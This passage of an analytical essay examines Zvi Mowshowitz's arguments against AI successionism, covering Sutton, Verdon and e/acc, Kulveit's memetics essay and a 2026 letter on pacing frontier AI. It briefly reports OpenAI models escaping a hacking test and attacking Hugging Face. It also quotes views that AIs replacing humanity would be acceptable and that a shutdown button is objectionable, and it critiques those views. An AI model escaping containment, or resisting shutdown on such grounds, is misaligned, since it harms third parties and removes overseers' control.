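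These statements are consistent if they refer to different times. Once superintelligence is widely available, every company, government and individual has a reason to hand over decisions, and somebody would have to restrain them all. Before it exists, the people to restrain are those who could build it. Mowshowitz says in the same post that preventing development would take far less coordination, and far less intrusive rules, than preventing use. On this reading, he agrees with Sutton that humans would lose the competition described in the fourth premise, and concludes that they should not build the superintelligence predicted in the third.

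His forecast therefore describes only what happens if people build superintelligence and let everyone compete with it. He published it to persuade them not to.

The freight example also shows a problem with Sutton's condition that change be voluntary. The owners chose every step, but neither wanted the result, and the public had no say. If a series of free choices is enough to make a change voluntary, the condition rules out very little. If people must also agree to the result, it requires a kind of collective decision that humanity has no way to make, according to his first premise.

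Mowshowitz acknowledges that collective decisions are not safe. On The Cognitive Revolution he said that if some group steers, power will concentrate in its hands, and if nobody steers, competition will hand more and more of civilisation to AIs. "None of these decisions are good," he said. "All of them sound terrifying." Sutton worries about the first danger, and his abstract opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and favours decentralised cooperation. Mowshowitz would presumably ask him what sustains that cooperation when somebody can win by dropping out.

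### The pacing letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter relevant to the first premise, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and by August Fist and Khan put the number at more than 1,300 in *Should we pace AI self improvement*. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jack Clark, who had reported Sutton's talk three years earlier.

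Mowshowitz endorsed the letter and said it noticeably increased his hope that humanity would survive. He also made clear that it called only for preparing ways to coordinate, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to an early tally he quoted, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, though he thought the share was much higher among the most prominent people.

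The letter partly supports Sutton. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. That is close to his first premise, and it comes from people in a good position to know, though they evidently think the situation could change. But asking for tools doesn't commit them to using them, and Fist and Khan were still asking what "pacing" means.

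There was some evidence of restraint without any agreement. That summer, OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was slowing its development afterwards, but reported that it had no interest in an extended pause. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thought nobody at a leading lab should be working on making AI more capable. Irving denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by carrying on whatever the others do. In his view, if the work is dangerous enough, a lab gains by stopping even if its rivals continue, and makes it easier for them to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree that things were that dangerous, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

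If Irving is right, Sutton's first premise matters less than it seems to, because labs could stop without any unified direction. Each lab would only have to see that continuing is against its own interests, though it might not see this in time.

Even successful pacing would not prove Sutton wrong, since he claimed only that succession will come "over time". Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, wanted a temporary slowdown in which progress would still be much faster than today's. People can also want to slow AI down and still want it to inherit the future. Daniel Faggella, who hopes for a worthy successor, supported the letter as a middle way between international tyranny and releasing uncontrollable AI "in all directions".

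Mowshowitz thinks a delay is useful only if someone uses it to work out how humans could stay in control in Phase 2. In February 2025 he knew of no good proposal for doing so. His fallback was to align an AI first and then ask it for the answer. He said this "could work", but that nobody should want it as their main plan.

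## Why does he think the view is dangerous, and how should its holders be answered?

Any agreement to hold AI back depends on the people who could build superintelligence, and some of them may not mind if it replaces us. In issue 137, from October 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that successionists are "sometimes estimated to constitute 10% of those working in AI labs". He didn't say whose estimate this was.

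### How an opinion could change the outcome

Mowshowitz doesn't set out in one place why the opinion matters in practice, but an argument can be put together from his posts:

1. Some people who would accept human replacement work at AI labs or influence those who do. He says this in issue 137.
2. If nobody changes course, humans will probably lose control. This is the "baseline scenario" of his February 2025 post.
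3. Someone who would accept that outcome has less reason to pay the cost of preventing it. This step is a reconstruction, though he does describe some successionists as thinking the transition "not worth trying to stop".
4. So such people should not be in charge of AI labs. This is also partly a reconstruction. He comes closest to it when he suggests a test for who should have authority there, which is whether they have a child.

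Two hypothetical managers illustrate the third step. They agree about the facts, and neither wants to harm anyone. Both put the chance that a new model will escape human control at 5%, and their company would lose its lead if it delayed the release. One thinks an AI takeover would be the worst thing that ever happened, so she delays. The other thinks a takeover would probably be fine, and releases the model.

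The argument works best against people who are indifferent to what replaces us. Someone who would accept only a worthy successor has a strong reason to be careful, because a careless builder will probably produce an unworthy one. Faggella, for example, supported the pacing letter. The argument also doesn't show that successionists cause most of the danger. In the story of the freight companies, both owners want to stay in control and lose it anyway.

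The evidence for the first step is thin. Even if the 10% figure is right, it matters a lot whether those people run the labs or have no say in what gets released. According to excerpts on Slashdot, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but that they occupy "stations of great influence". He was reporting what he had heard at dinners and conferences, which is some evidence but not a count of how many influential people hold the view.

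Page is the clearest example of the view's influence, though an odd one. Musk traces OpenAI to his quarrel with Page, and Mowshowitz adds that Musk later founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. If so, the damage came from Musk's alarm at a view he rejected, which is a reason to take some care in answering it.

### Saying it openly

In December 2023, Mowshowitz advised Verdon to say what he believed, in public and without irony, writing, "I will be right here with this microphone." The advice was fair to Verdon, but it also suited Verdon's opponents, because Mowshowitz expected most people to recoil from the view once they heard it. He judged even the more reasonable e/acc positions to be "deeply unpopular".

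Mowshowitz also wanted a debate. Patel had offered to hold one, but Verdon declined and accused him of promoting dubious cryptocurrencies. Patel then offered to drop the moderator and stream the debate live so nobody could edit it unfairly, and Verdon declined again. Verdon had also backed out of an earlier debate with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. When Verdon said he would debate Connor Leahy instead, Mowshowitz approved and suggested possible moderators. One reader thought a debate might be valuable even if it only established that the two sides expected the same outcomes.

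Mowshowitz did not think Verdon had to give up his pseudonym to be candid. Forbes had identified Verdon with voice-matching software and justified publishing his name by pointing to his growing influence. It denied that this was doxxing, which it defined as the malicious exposure of private details such as a home address. Mowshowitz told Forbes that if it was going to doxx people, it should at least admit it. He saw nothing wrong with a pseudonym that builds a reputation over time, presumably because readers can still hold its owner to his earlier statements.

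But Forbes's reason closely resembles the first step of the argument from influence. If a view matters because of who holds it, the public has some interest in knowing that the founder of e/acc also runs a start-up developing hardware for AI. Mowshowitz could answer that people can judge the movement's ideas without knowing this, and that if journalists expose people who state unpopular views, others will keep theirs private. The second point seems stronger, since he wants successionists to speak up.

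### One label for several positions

The surveys behind Mowshowitz's 15% figure covered people willing to display the e/acc label on Twitter, so they are weak evidence about views in AI labs. He gave neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question. The wording matters because accepting human extinction is different from hoping that conscious minds will spread beyond biology, and Verdon's defenders say he holds the second view.

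Mowshowitz believed that most of the other e/acc supporters wanted people to survive and had not thought through what the founder was proposing. He complained that the shared label made it hard to argue with either group. When the technology writer Mike Solana called e/acc "just a funny, technologically progressive meme" and not even a movement, Mowshowitz called this gaslighting. He replied that memes do not write manifestos, put badges of loyalty in people's profiles, or declare everyone who disagrees an enemy. A reader objected, correctly, that an idea can turn people into rude fanatics before it becomes a movement, but this wouldn't have reassured Mowshowitz.

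Mowshowitz compared e/acc to Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi, with effective altruism as Luigi. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. He thought accelerationists had taken up a caricature of the opposite position. He also thought dividing everyone into accelerationists and "decels" was bad politics. So far, the accelerationists' opponents had mostly been libertarians who like technology. If accelerationists turned the quarrel into a public fight, they would face voters, who like technology much less.

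His own use of "successionist" has a similar fault. In issue 137 he applies it to people who would willingly give way to a worthy successor, people who would let nature take its course, and people who think replacement is inevitable and so not worth resisting. Someone in the last group might dread the outcome. His heading also calls these people "excited" about AI killing everyone, but he then says they would usually prefer that nobody now alive be killed early and that today's children be allowed to grow up. He is entitled to be appalled by this view, since it still leads to a future without humanity, but the heading misdescribes it.

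### His answers in October 2025

In issue 137, he also responded to the Wall Street Journal's essay on "Cheerful Apocalyptics". By then he was less patient than he had been with Verdon. He said he disagreed with such people "in the strongest terms" and asked whether one remark even deserved a response. Most of his answers are a line or two long, and matching them to the remarks they address takes some inference.

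In the Slashdot excerpts, Sutton asks why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than them. Mowshowitz seems to have this in mind when he adds "presumably kill you" to the list of things AI might do and asks why that shouldn't happen too. He means that being able to do something is no reason for others to accept it.

Sutton also told the Journal that AIs are like children, and asked whether parents would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Mowshowitz answered that he has three children, doesn't want AI to kill them, and wants them to have children of their own. He added that "calling an AI your child doesn't make it one", adapting a joke attributed to Abraham Lincoln about how many legs a dog has if you call its tail a leg.

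That is a good reply to the claim that AIs should inherit the world because they are our offspring. It doesn't fully answer Sutton's question about the button, which is about how to treat a mind we have made, whatever we call it. One could respond that parents restrain a child who is about to hurt a sibling, and nobody thinks this makes the child a slave.

The Journal's writer then asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". This goes further than anything in his interview with Patel, but he didn't say the condition would ever be met.

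Lanier had told the Journal about an idea he called "crazy", that having children makes people too committed to the human species. On this view, parents have caught a kind of mind virus and nobody should trust them on the subject. Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion, saying it would be "highly reasonable" to give authority at a leading lab only to people who have a child. He explained that children force people to live occasionally in "near mode", where they have to think about particular people and not just the cosmos.

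It is hard to tell how serious he was. It would work badly as a rule, since Page already had children when he and Musk quarrelled, and plenty of childless people want humanity to continue. But it makes a fair point about bias, because if having children can distort someone's judgement about the future, so can having none, or having a career in AI.

In the same issue, Mowshowitz responded to Raymond Arnold, a writer on AI risk, who had argued that biological humans would probably not last long among many competing superintelligences. Arnold thought nobody knew whether what came afterwards would be valuable. Mowshowitz agreed, but said that even if he were confident it would be, this "wouldn't mean we should accept us being wiped out". In 2023 he had left unclear whether his objection depended on the successors being worthless. By 2025 it did not, although he still gave no general principle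 for weighing their lives against ours.

### Was he fair to the people he answered?

In the sharpest complaint about the December 2023 post, a reader found "a great deal of incuriosity" about Verdon's beliefs. The reader said Mowshowitz had spent much of the post on what Yudkowsky thought Verdon believed, although Verdon had published a manifesto. The complaint is largely justified. Mowshowitz said he was confident Verdon would accept his summary, but he left out the manifesto's prediction about zombies, which bears directly on whether Verdon wanted a future empty of value.

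Another reader thought people had traded so many insults that Mowshowitz could follow the argument for months without coming across one of its most important disagreements. He suggested that people ask each other about that disagreement in every exchange. Someone else relayed a friend's view that it was "horrifically disingenuous" to accuse people of welcoming a murderous AI merely because they did not think humans were special. The friend thought the two camps shared most of their philosophy, apart from e/acc's faith in markets.

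Verdon is partly to blame for being misread. One commenter said that he hides his meaning behind irony and technical language, so that the same passage can be read in several ways, only some of which involve consciousness. This makes misreading him easier to forgive, but it also makes it more important to ask him what he means before announcing it. Mowshowitz did at least keep asking for the debate.

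### Kulveit's explanation

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit tries to explain why people who build AI would be drawn to successionism. He says most of them know the basic argument for worrying, that humans would probably not stay in control of minds far more powerful than their own. They work on such minds anyway, and almost nobody wants to see themselves as the villain, so they are under pressure to find an account in which their work is heroic, history is on their side and the future will be good. Successionism is one such account. A more common one is that it's better for the good guys to build powerful AI first. Kulveit expects the pressure to increase as powerful AI gets closer, and to be strongest among those who know the people building it.

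In the argument from influence, successionism makes AI builders careless, but Kulveit thinks people adopt the belief because they are building AI. If he is right, talking a researcher out of it might achieve little, because she could find another justification and keep working. Kulveit still considers the belief dangerous because it provides "moral cover for what would otherwise be recognized as evil".

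He offers no survey or experiment to support this. A simpler explanation for any concentration of successionists in AI labs is that people who already like the idea of artificial minds may choose to work on them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kulveit quotes, called future machines our "mind children" in the 1980s, long before anyone had much reason to feel guilty about building them.

Mowshowitz disputed a similar diagnosis in issue 137. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the start-up Mechanize, had argued that the path of technology is inevitable, and that they might as well automate all jobs before somebody else did. A commentator he calls Jan, probably Kulveit, had offered an account of their motives. Mowshowitz thought Jan was "importantly mistaken", and that the three knew they looked like villains and were exaggerating the image to attract recruits and publicity.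 If so, they weren't relieving any distress about their self-image. But Mowshowitz was guessing at their motives too, and his reply to their argument was better. He said that even if people discover technologies rather than invent them freely, they can choose the order, and early choices can last, as with the QWERTY keyboard he was typing on.

None of this shows that successionism is false. A surgeon has strong motives to believe that her operations help people, and they may well do so. Kulveit says he is setting aside whether the view is true. One commenter called it "bad form" to psychologise political opponents before answering their arguments, and thought a very similar essay could be written about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit partly agreed, saying that he had overlapping concerns about the ideology of doom and could have used several examples.

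*The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives its actual objections in an appendix, and some of them are more useful against a careful successionist than anything in Mowshowitz's October replies. It points out that people often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, and then act as if they had shown that the form we are likely to get is good. It also argues that humanity could become much wiser before deciding whether to hand the future to AI, and that anyone who wants to do so now would have to use force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit it.

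Kulveit warns against answering successionists by flatly denying that AIs could matter morally. He thinks the denial is unsound and that AIs will argue persuasively for themselves. Mowshowitz doesn't rely on that denial. He wrote in issue 137 that if future AIs do matter, humans may have to choose between treating them horribly and granting them claims that could end in human disempowerment or extinction. He said that anyone who expects to face that choice can avoid it by coordinating not to build such AIs.
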